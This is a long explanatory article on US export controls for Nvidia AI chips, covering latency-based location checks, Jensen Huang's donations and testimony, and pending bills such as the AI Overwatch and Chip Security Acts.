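Fleet Intelligence, the last of the safeguards, is software that lets a customer prove which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia offered it as a way to detect smuggling without relying only on visits and paperwork.

A computer's internet address roughly indicates its location, but a smuggler can disguise the address by sending traffic through another country. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre, and a transmitter can imitate its signals. Delay measurements are harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

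The check starts when a trusted server in a known place, called a checkpoint, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, while the checkpoint times the reply. The signature proves which chip answered, and because the number is different every time, nobody can prepare an answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is

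distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a checkpoint in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the machine is within 1,000 km. It could be in Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away. A signal to Shanghai would need at least 19 milliseconds each way, or 38 in total. Even if a smuggler used a faster link through the air or by satellite, the round trip at the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, would take more than 25 milliseconds.

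Real replies take longer than these minimums because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network might appear to be in Shanghai, and someone would have to check. A chip in Shanghai should not appear to be in Malaysia unless someone extracts its secret key or tampers with the checkpoint.

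Checkpoints also have to be in the right places. Guangzhou is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond limit at a checkpoint in Hanoi would not rule out a machine in southern China. Nvidia would need a stricter limit in Hanoi or measurements from several checkpoints to compare.

Fleet Intelligence probably uses this method. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that would locate chips by measuring the delay in communicating with the company's servers. That software appears to be what Nvidia now calls Fleet Intelligence, though the released version may work differently. An Nvidia official said the software would locate a chip about as accurately as other internet services do, which usually means getting the country right but not always the city.

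Nvidia first offered its fleet management software as "opt-in", and in May 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence generally available as a free service for monitoring chips' health and integrity, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Under the November programme, Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run the software. The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not an American cloud company or, apparently, a foreign business that buys chips for its own use. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require location checks.

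Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the software. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible "backdoors" in its chips. Other governments may also dislike machines in their data centres sending records to an American company, especially as BIS can use those records in its audits.

### What a location check would miss

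Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, while Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000. Even if Nvidia extends the software to every foreign neocloud, it will work only on machines that are connected and running it.

A chip cannot respond to a checkpoint while it is still in its box. Nvidia could treat a prolonged failure to respond as a warning if it knew which chips each customer should have and set a deadline for switching them on. But Huang said computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery, and a smuggler could move them to China in that time.

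Once there, the chips could presumably run without the software. According to Parameter, customers keep complete control of their systems while sharing their location. Nvidia could prevent evasion by making chips stop working when they fail a check, but its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips should not have "kill switches", partly because hackers could exploit them. Without a kill switch, Nvidia can learn from a failed check that a chip is missing but cannot stop anyone from using it.

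The software would still expose relabelled dummy servers like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. A dummy has no chip to sign the random number, and a new label does not change a real chip's key. If someone in Malaysia forwarded the checkpoint's message to the real machine in Shanghai, the extra travel time would reveal the forwarding.

Location software cannot detect a Chinese customer renting remote access to a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is still where it should be. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed Huang on such rentals, including to customers that might have links to China's military. Huang said the users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers".

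Nvidia says it is applying the government's November rule on remote access worldwide. To do that, it has to learn which companies rent the chips and who ultimately owns those companies. It will get much of that information from the cloud companies, which earn money from the rentals.

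## Questions about Huang's ties to President Trump

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told Huang at the Senate hearing that the central issue was his "cozy, back scratching relationship with the president". *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, an unofficial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), records the exchange. Warren had made a similar charge in her opening statement, asking why the administration had not stopped the chips from reaching China and suggesting that donations from Huang and Nvidia might be the reason.

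| Date | Gift or decision | Who paid | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2025 | $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund | Nvidia, Huang believes; Warren says Huang | Unknown |
| Early April 2025 | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago, reportedly $1 million a head | Huang says he did not | Huang says he was a guest |
| 9 April 2025 | Government restricts H20 sales to China | No payment | |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have promised H20 licences | No payment | |
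| August 2025 | Trump sets a 15 per cent government share of H20 sales | Nobody, according to Nvidia's lawyer | Trump |
| October 2025 | $25 million for the White House ballroom | Nvidia | Someone from the White House |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales, with 25 per cent for the government | Nvidia, through a tariff | Trump |

These dates only partly fit the idea of a bargain. Within days of the dinner, Nvidia lost the right to sell the H20 freely, and it received a promise of licences three months before the White House asked for money for the ballroom. Only the H200 decision came soon after a large gift.

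### The inauguration and the dinner

Warren said Huang had donated $1 million to the inauguration. When Van Hollen asked whether Nvidia had made the contribution, Huang answered, "I believe we did," so the money probably came from the company. Amazon, Meta and Google each gave $1 million to the same fund, so the gift did little to set Nvidia apart.

Warren also said Huang had paid "a million more to dine with Trump at Mar-a-Lago". Huang denied this twice under oath. He told Van Hollen that he had gone to Florida to receive an award, and said "I was invited to dinner because he heard I was in Florida". By "he" Huang presumably meant the president.

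Huang's denial is firm but covers only himself. Van Hollen did not ask whether Nvidia or anyone else had paid for the seat. If the dinner raised money for a political committee, the committee's filings with the Federal Election Commission should show whether they did, because such committees must name their larger donors.

NPR reported that April, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner at Mar-a-Lago. This is a weak example of a favour, because the government restricted the chip anyway and any promise Huang obtained lasted only a few days.

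### The request for the ballroom

Private donors are paying for the ballroom, a $300 million project on the site of the White House's East Wing. In his House interview, Huang said "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" about it, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). The White House contact "presented options of what other people have done", and Nvidia's board chose the top one, $25 million. Huang said he had not thought to object that the request was inappropriate.

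Huang did not know who had called. He said of Trump, "It wasn't him," and to his knowledge it was not Lutnick either (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). NBC News, citing one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a longtime Trump fundraiser who works outside the government. This is plausible because the White House's pledge form listed her as the main contact.

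The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026) quotes Meeks, the House Democrat, telling reporters after the interview that "the Trump administration had solicited a donation", which matches what Huang said. Novaknown attributes a stronger claim to Meeks, that Trump solicited the gift himself, which Huang's testimony contradicts.

Nvidia gave the money through the Trust for the National Mall, a non-profit, and asked for anonymity. Huang told reporters on 28 October 2025 that the company had donated, without saying how much. Two weeks later the White House published a list of 37 donors, which did not include Nvidia.

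Warren wrote to Nvidia about the gift on 3 December 2025, and Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for external affairs, answered on 16 December. Finkle (2025) called the donation "voluntary" and "purely charitable", and compared it with the private gifts that had helped build the Washington Monument. He gave no amount and did not mention that the White House had asked for the money. The gift could still have been voluntary, but the request was probably what Warren most needed to know. Huang did not describe it to Congress until a year later.

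At the Senate hearing, Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, raised the gift again. Huang confirmed the $25 million but said it was "not for President Trump's ballroom, for United States ballroom". He is right that the building will belong to the government, but a president can still badly want it built. Federal bribery law also covers money that an official seeks for someone else in return for an official act, so a corrupt bargain would be illegal even if the money went to a charity.

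Nvidia's gift was large, but Apple, the Adelson family and the telecommunications billionaire Charles Ergen gave at the same level. *The Washington Post* obtained a spreadsheet listing 67 donations totaling $333 million, an average of about $5 million.

### Whether the gift bought the H200 decision

Meeks told reporters that the administration had allowed H200 sales "within a couple of months" of the gift. Khanna, the other Democrat at the House interview, added that the request came while the administration was reviewing its export policy. On 31 October 2025, Huang said it was up to Trump whether Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips in China.

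Huang also had many chances to make his case to Trump. Fortune (2025) reports that he met Trump on 3 December, the day Warren sent her letter and five days before the H200 announcement. Occhino cites a *Financial Times* report that Huang's efforts to persuade Trump on the H200 had frustrated national security officials.

Huang testified that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the decision. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the company's support for the United States was "independent of any business interests". A spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke said of the president, "He can't be bought."

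The terms of the H200 deal give these denials some support. Huang told the House committees that Trump first wanted half of the proceeds, that Huang offered 15 per cent, and that they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). At that rate, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for a single quarter would yield about $600 million for the government, 24 times the $25 million ballroom gift. A company that had already bought the decision would not expect to pay so much more for it. But Huang also called the chance to sell in China "a big gift" for Nvidia, and the donation would have been a cheap way to get a friendly hearing.

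AMD also received permission to sell comparable chips. The White House's list of donors does not include AMD, but this is weak evidence that it did not donate, because the list also omitted Nvidia. Nvidia did not get permission to sell its Blackwell chips, which Huang had wanted more.

There is also evidence that Trump was willing to act against the company. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources who say he approved curbs on Nvidia's chips three times while Lutnick stalled. If the sources are right, a bargain between Huang and Trump does not explain the delay well, and it is more useful to ask why Lutnick held back. Trump's administration tightened the rules on 19 November 2026, long after Nvidia made its gift.

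Nvidia could also refuse a demand for money. Teter, its general counsel, told the House committees that the administration had expected 15 per cent of H20 revenue and that the company never paid it. Gooding quotes his reason in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*: "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Teter recalled Trump "casting around" and asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 per cent. He said Huang explained how each rate would affect the business. That sounds less like haggling than Huang's own account of the H200 talks, although the two men may have been describing different conversations.

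Teter's testimony makes it harder to argue that Nvidia had to do whatever the White House wanted. But Nvidia could cite a legal problem with the 15 per cent share. It had no such excuse for refusing the ballroom request, which was for a donation to a charity, and refusing would have disappointed the president.

To show a bargain, investigators would need evidence connecting the gift to the licences. This could include the caller mentioning chips, Nvidia's Washington staff telling the board what $25 million would achieve, or White House papers showing that the H200 review changed course after the pledge. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999) that bribery requires an intent to exchange something of value for an official act, so a gift meant only to create goodwill is not enough. Nobody has published evidence of an exchange. YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia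 China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) reports that the filings show no agreement linking the donation to the decision, but a corrupt agreement would be unlikely to appear in filings.

Some of the evidence may no longer exist. Huang told the House committees that he could not recall whether he had deleted messages exchanged with Trump or Lutnick, his two main contacts in the administration. Mollman reports that Huang had changed the settings on some of his messages so that they would not be saved. Huang rarely texted Trump and never emailed him. They spoke by phone a handful of times in the year before the Megaspeed affair became public. Huang usually took the calls in private, so no Nvidia employee would normally have been listening, and phone records could show when the two men talked but not what they said.

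Teter said his lawyers had received a letter from the White House with an instruction about executive privilege, which lets a president keep some confidential communications within the executive branch. He had not read the letter, knew of no authority the White House had to instruct him, and said the instruction had not limited his answers to Congress.

The request is troubling even if there was no bargain. Trump was about to decide whether Nvidia could sell advanced chips in a market Huang had valued at about $50 billion, and somebody acting for his White House asked the company for money. Nvidia could not know what would happen if it refused. Most of the Democrats' questions have been about what Nvidia got for its money, but the White House had more control over the situation, since it could have waited until after the export decision to ask, or not asked at all.

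### How Trump and Vance helped bring Huang back

Trump has been open about his part in Huang's return. According to Occhino, Trump said he had been in contact with Nvidia's board "directly and indirectly", and on 23 November 2026 he told CNBC, "I convinced them." His communications director, Steven Cheung, said Trump was "totally involved".

Huang said at the Senate hearing that Trump had called him twice during his 11 days out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return, Mollman and Feldman report.

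Vance's offer may explain the government "input" that had reassured the board about national security. That input would have given the directors a reason for confidence if an official took them through the intelligence on Alice Huang, but not if the official only passed on the president's wishes.

Trump gave his own reasons in the CNBC interview, which ChinaTechNews.com reproduces in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). "We have to protect our geniuses," he said. He conceded that Huang had shown bad judgment in "somewhat unrelated incidents" but said "a very thorough investigation" had found that Huang did nothing wrong. He also said that Xi considered Huang the most brilliant person in the business, which may not reassure critics who fear Chinese influence over Huang.

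It is not clear which investigation Trump meant. The Justice Department was still running its criminal inquiry into Megaspeed, and the law firm that Nvidia's board had hired had not finished its work. Ten days later, during the Senate hearing, Trump treated the government's investigation of Nvidia as unfinished, writing on Truth Social that it "should be strong, tough, and concise". He added that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

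On 4 December Trump told Fox News that he had seen nothing criminal in Huang's testimony. He said senators of both parties had been rough on Huang, "and he deserved it perhaps". Trump may be right about the testimony, but prosecutors work for him and now know which result he expects.

Some Democrats see the reinstatement as another return for Nvidia's donation to the White House ballroom. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has linked the donation to Trump's handling of the intelligence allegations. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Huang in a letter released on 7 December whether the donation had influenced Trump's efforts to bring him back, according to The News International's *US Senator Blumenthal questions Nvidia's $25mn donation to Trump's White House ballroom* (2026).

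The inference is weaker here than for the H200. Nvidia had made the gift more than a year earlier, and Trump had other reasons to act. He admired Huang, and Nvidia regained nearly $1 trillion in market value when the board reinstated him, much of it in ordinary people's retirement savings. Still, presidents do not normally help choose the head of a private company, especially while their Justice Department is investigating one of the company's largest customers in the region.

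### Officials' holdings of Nvidia shares

Warren said at the hearing that Trump "apparently" still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family's company "evidently" held some too. In the same statement, which YubaNet reproduces, she said that members of the administration had "made money off Nvidia's sales to China". She cited no filing for these claims.

The president must disclose his investments, but the federal forms give values in broad bands, such as $5 million to $25 million or $25 million to $50 million, so they can confirm her figure only roughly. He must also report individual trades. YAC News, a small outlet, says that Trump's accounts bought Nvidia shares around the time of the H200 approval. The dates matter because a purchase shortly before the announcement would look much worse than one after it. It also matters who chose the shares. The administration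 has previously said that an outside financial institution manages Trump's portfolio and that neither he nor his family has a role.

The president is exempt from the main federal conflict-of-interest law, so even a well-timed trade would not break it, as YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026) points out. Congress exempted him because he cannot easily step aside from decisions that only a president can make. Insider-trading law has no such exemption, but prosecutors would have to show that somebody traded on confidential information.

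Lutnick is not exempt from the conflict-of-interest law. Warren did not name his family's company, but she presumably meant Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he led before he joined the government and his sons took over. The law counts the investments of an official's spouse and minor children as the official's own, but not those of adult children, so Lutnick could lawfully have handled Nvidia's licences if he no longer had any stake in the firm himself.

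A financial firm's holdings are also hard to interpret. Large investment managers file quarterly lists of the American shares they control. These lists can include shares held for clients, and they leave out short sales, which are one way to bet that a price will fall. A firm could therefore report millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and gain nothing when the price rises.

Warren's claim about profits from China is her weakest, because licensed sales there were a small part of Nvidia's business and probably had little effect on the share price. Huang's reinstatement could more plausibly have enriched a shareholder. The stock jumped more than 30 per cent when he returned, so if Trump owned $20 million of it, the minimum consistent with Warren's description, he would have gained at least $6 million in a day. Trump's intervention would then have been a conflict of interest in the everyday sense,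 whatever his motive.

### How far Republicans joined in

Republican senators were as harsh as Democrats about smuggling and Alice Huang, but in published accounts of the hearing, the questions about donations came from Democrats. Scott's opening statement did not mention Trump or the ballroom. In Hendrix's transcript, Scott came closest to criticising the president when he told Huang that neither his wealth nor how "indispensable" anyone thought him made any difference. Trump had been saying for ten days that the country could not do without Huang. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, spent about half his time praising Huang, according to Decoding Fox News.

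The pattern was similar in the House, where Meeks asked whether Alice Huang had ever urged Huang to lobby Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales. "Absolutely not, sir," Huang replied, and he denied talking to her about his conversations with Trump. The two Republican chairmen released the full transcript, including Huang's account of the White House request, and picked out six excerpts for the press. The excerpts, which appear in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), cover subjects such as his security clearance and his ignorance of Chinese intelligence law, but none is about Trump or the donation.

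Republicans have been more willing to question the reinstatement. Cornyn doubted the assurance about national security, which rested partly on what Trump's own officials had told the directors. If the directors testify, as Ricketts wants, senators could also ask them what Trump and Vance's officials said.

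## The export-control bills before Congress

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, questioned Huang about a bill of his that had failed a year earlier. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill", and asked how Huang could now say he supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

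Banks and Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy and authorises military spending. The Congressional Record (2025) prints the amendment's text. The act would have given American customers a "right to first refusal" when a chipmaker applied for a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another adversary, according to *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist.

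The Senate passed its defense bill, which included GAIN AI, by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin does not measure support for GAIN AI. That December, House and Senate negotiators left GAIN AI out of the compromise bill. Nvidia had lobbied for the removal with the White House's backing.

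Banks's $5 million figure may overstate what Nvidia spent lobbying on this legislation. Companies report their total federal lobbying spending each quarter and list the subjects they raised, but they don't break down the spending by bill. If Banks took the figure from those reports, it also includes Nvidia's lobbying on taxes, tariffs and other subjects.

Part of GAIN AI survives in BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires the seller to certify that exports to China will not delay American orders. Senator Jim Banks's office credits his bill with that idea. But the administration can rewrite the rule at any time. Banks and Warren have since backed a bill that would turn much of it into law.

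### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House in December 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, approved it 42 to 2 the next month. Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April 2026 with Warren and four other senators, two from each party. Banks, Warren and two of the other sponsors, Pete Ricketts and Catherine Cortez Masto, later questioned Huang at the hearing.

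The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data-centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips would need a licence if they are going to a company that is located or headquartered in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. "Restricted" chips are the most powerful covered ones, and BIS would have to refuse every licence for them.

| Chip | Why it falls where it does | Result |
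|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP of 2,368 is below the limits, but its memory is faster than 1,400 gigabytes per second | Covered: licence possible |
| H200 | TPP of 15,832 is above 4,800 but below 21,000 | Covered: licence possible |
| B200 | TPP of about 36,000 is above 21,000 | Restricted: no licence |
| Any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Restricted from a TPP of 4,800, or less if the chip is dense | No licence, even if weaker than the H200 |

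The 21,000 threshold comes from the January rule. A density test also restricts chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they reach 21 TPP per square millimetre. The H200 narrowly passes, at about 19. The date limit would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the threshold, and the memory test covers the H20, which Nvidia had designed to avoid the earlier restrictions. Gaming cards are not covered because they are not marketed for data centres.

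For the H200, the Senate text is much harsher than the January rule, at least initially. It would cancel every existing licence for covered chips on the day it became law. BIS would then have to refuse every new application within one business day. These refusals would continue until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a report on how to win the AI race. The report would have to assess whether China would stop making its own chips if it could buy American ones. The main argument for selling is that China would stop, so the administration would have to put its evidence in writing.

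The text sets no deadline for the strategy and does not require Congress to approve it. An administration could therefore send a short report within weeks if it wanted to resume H200 sales, or delay it for years if it wanted to stop them.

After that, BIS could license covered chips again, but it would have to send two congressional committees each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. The wait would be 60 days for anything sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans.

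BIS would also have to certify that the sale will not harm the American lead in total computing power. Read strictly, this requirement might forbid every sale, since any chip sold to China adds to China's total. Officials would presumably read it more loosely and ask whether a sale makes a noticeable difference to the lead.

Mast's version would give Congress more power to act on the notice. Lawmakers could block a sale within 30 days by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, compares this to how Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976.

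Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. Such a resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and a president would be unlikely to sign one blocking a licence that the administration's own officials had proposed. Notifying Congress might matter more than giving it the power to block a licence. The public learned which chip sales BIS had approved only when Mast published the records in November. Under either version, members would have seen each application before BIS approved it.

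The Senate text would also ease licensing for some American companies. A cloud company that BIS designated as a "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to most countries without a licence, as long as it kept control of them. The company would have to vet its customers, submit to annual audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners based in China or the other countries of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company.

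### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help officials find chips that had already left the country. Stricter licensing does little to stop smugglers, because they do not apply for licences. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsor the bill in the House, where a committee approved it unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

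As Cotton introduced it, the bill gave companies 180 days to add location verification to the advanced chips they export. An exporter that learned a chip was in the wrong place or had been tampered with would have to tell BIS. Nvidia can currently choose whether to look for missing chips, and its Fleet Intelligence requirement is company policy that later management could drop. The bill would also apply to AMD and other chipmakers.

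The version heading for the defense bill seems to be more flexible. Faisal describes it as directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or "inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring could be as simple as regular reports of the serial numbers a customer holds, which would be cheaper than location tracking and add nothing to the chip. But a count that relied on stickers would repeat the weakness that the Super Micro defendants allegedly exploited.

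### Renting chips abroad and the Remote Access Security Act

Chinese companies can rent remote access to restricted chips instead of smuggling them. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, all of which involve handing over an item. A rented chip stays in the data centre, so the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated remote access as a service that generally needs no export licence.

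The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add remote use of a controlled item over a network as a fourth entry on the list. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsors the bill, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It is the only one of the four bills to have passed either chamber on its own.

RASA gives the Commerce Department the power to require licences for remote access and to punish violations, but does not itself forbid any rentals. The department would decide which customers, chips and amounts of computing power to control, and could choose to leave rentals to China unrestricted.

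BIS has already tried to narrow the gap without the bill, through its rule of 19 November 2026 on chips sent to data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule is indirect, since it licenses the hardware while the government's real concern is the customer. It works well enough for chips that are about to be shipped, but is more awkward to apply when the chips arrived years ago and the operator signs up a new client. A company that objected might argue in court that BIS was exceeding its powers, an argument that RASA would make much harder.

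Chinese companies evidently want to use the gap while it lasts. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that in November, before the rule came out, they were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China because they feared the scandal would lead Washington to restrict it.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is about the machines that make chips. A modern chip factory needs hundreds of them, including lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the lithography market, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. The United States already bars its equipment makers from supplying or servicing China's advanced factories. Dutch and Japanese rules have gaps that the American rules do not, so foreign competitors have taken some of the business American firms gave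 up.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign-made machines that depend on American parts or technology. These include ASML's machines, because the company makes their light sources in California. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version of the bill.

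Servicing may matter more than new sales because Chinese factories already own many ASML machines. These need spare parts, software updates and visits from trained engineers to keep working accurately. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described a bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. Negotiators later softened the bill. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

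The change moves the decision from Congress to BIS. The bill would be close to the original ban if BIS refused most applications, but would have little effect on Chinese factories if BIS approved most of them. Several senators who support the bill have spent weeks complaining about how BIS handled the H200 licences, so it is a little surprising that they accepted the change.

### How the bills would apply to four cases

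The four bills overlap less than the debate about them suggests.

| Case | Position in early December 2026 | Main bill that applies | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS licenses H200s for a Chinese firm | Legal on conditions | AI Overwatch | Chips already delivered |
| Someone smuggles a server to China through Malaysia | Illegal | Chip Security | Older chips, and machines kept offline |
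| A Chinese developer rents chips in Singapore | Legal below a size limit; the data centre may need a licence above it | RASA | Customers using front companies |
| An allied firm services chipmaking machines in China | Depends largely on the ally's own rules | MATCH | Unrestricted machines, and repairs by Chinese engineers |

Alibaba, for example, has approval to buy 75,000 H200s. The Senate version of AI Overwatch would cancel whatever remained of that licence. Nvidia could apply again once the strategy was released, but BIS would have to certify that the government had no information that Alibaba supported China's military. An official could hardly certify that, because the Defense Department has put Alibaba on its list of companies linked to that military. The same problem would arise with Tencent, Baidu and BYD. ByteDance would be an easier case. For buyers like it, the Act would bring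 delay and publicity but perhaps no refusal.

The other bills would barely affect this sale. A location check would show that Alibaba's chips are in China, where the licence allows them, and neither RASA nor the MATCH Act covers chips that a Chinese company buys for itself.

In the Malaysian case, prosecutors can already charge the smugglers if they find them, and the Chip Security Act would help find them. If a server meant for Kuala Lumpur stopped responding, or responded too slowly, the exporter would have to report it. BIS could then send an inspector within weeks instead of learning about the shipment from an informer a year later. BIS would still not have the server back, and the bill does not require Nvidia to disable stolen chips.

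AI Overwatch might help a little here by letting trusted American companies supply data centres in Malaysia with chips that the companies still own and control. Local firms could then rent computing power and would have less need to buy chips, but renting would be little use to a buyer who wanted to smuggle them.

The existing rule and RASA differ most on the rental in Singapore. If a data centre there lets Chinese developers use 500 H200s in total, they have access to about 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million at which the November rule applies. Under RASA, Commerce could set a lower limit, or require a licence for particular customers whatever the amount. AI Overwatch as Banks introduced it would not cover the rental, because the Chinese developer never receives the chip. Faisal reports that the version for the defense bill also targets remote access, with wording backed by Dave McCormick,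 a Pennsylvania Republican. That version's effect would depend on whether Congress restricts the rentals itself or, as in RASA, leaves that to Commerce.

Of the bills, only the MATCH Act would cover a Dutch engineer repairing a lithography machine in Shanghai. Such repairs don't involve Nvidia chips, but they affect how many chips Chinese factories can make for Huawei, and therefore how much Chinese companies need Nvidia's.

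The four bills cannot recover the hundreds of thousands of chips that researchers think smugglers have already taken to China. They would also do little to stop an approved buyer from passing H200s to a military laboratory in the same city. AI Overwatch would make that transfer illegal without a licence, but a location check accurate only to within a few hundred kilometres would not detect it. None of the bills would reveal to BIS who really controls a company like Megaspeed.

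### Objections and replies

Nvidia is the biggest opponent of both AI Overwatch and the Chip Security Act, according to an anonymous former congressional aide quoted in The Straits Times. The company declined to comment. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, says the measures could weaken American companies against foreign competitors and complicate export policy.

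The Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia very little in the short run, because it cannot sell those chips to China now and has stopped shipping even the H200 there. The more serious loss would be the chance of future sales. Huang has said that he would like to sell Blackwells to China, and Trump, who has changed his mind about Nvidia's chips before, might allow it if no law prevented him.

ASML has more to lose at once. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML expects roughly that much revenue from China this year, about 20 per cent of its total, so the estimate seems to assume that it would lose nearly all its business there. It might keep a good part of that business under the softened servicing rule.

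Allied governments may resist for reasons beyond money. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, describes ASML as Europe's leading technology company and expects renewed American pressure on it to cut its Chinese sales. The Netherlands and Japan regard export licences as their own decision, and a deadline set in Washington makes their ministers look as if they are taking orders. They also have to consider how China might respond. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing denounced the three measures in July. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs, and could retaliate against a small country more easily than against the United States.

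Supporters reply that one country's controls do not work if its allies' companies can fill the orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* describes the machines as "chokepoint" technologies, meaning that a few companies control them and China has no good substitute. This is a good argument for coordination but does less to justify ultimatums. If foreign manufacturers expect more ultimatums, they will have a reason to remove American parts from their machines, which would eventually leave Washington with less control than it has now.

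Critics of tracking object that hackers could exploit any new channel through which a chip reports its location, and that customers may not believe an American promise that it sends nothing else. Chinese regulators mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking when they questioned Nvidia about the H20. Buyers in the Gulf or India might have the same worry and choose Chinese chips.

The security risk depends on how the check is designed. A chip that signs a random number and sends it back need not reveal anything about the customer's work, and independent researchers could test whether it does. The risk is greater if the software also collects records of how customers use their chips. Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes its security objection harder to press, although a company can reasonably prefer a system it designed to one the government prescribes.

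Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, objects to attaching the chip measures to the defense bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill without them, partly because he thinks they would harm the American AI chip industry. His procedural objection has some merit. Members will have to vote yes or no on a very long bill, and few will have read the technical thresholds that will decide for years which chips a company may sell. But the House committee has debated all three measures, and the sponsors published their texts months ago, so they have received more scrutiny than many riders to the defense bill.

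The dispute over presidential power is harder to settle. Presidents have used export licences in negotiations, and Trump could offer Xi some access to Blackwells in return for concessions on rare earths or other issues. A law forbidding the licences would prevent him from making that offer. Banks and his allies avoid presenting the bill as a restraint on Trump. FDD Action (2026) says it would "codify President Trump's prohibition" on exports of the most capable chips. That is accurate but incomplete. The prohibition is already in force, so the main effect of a law would be to stop Trump from lifting it on his own.

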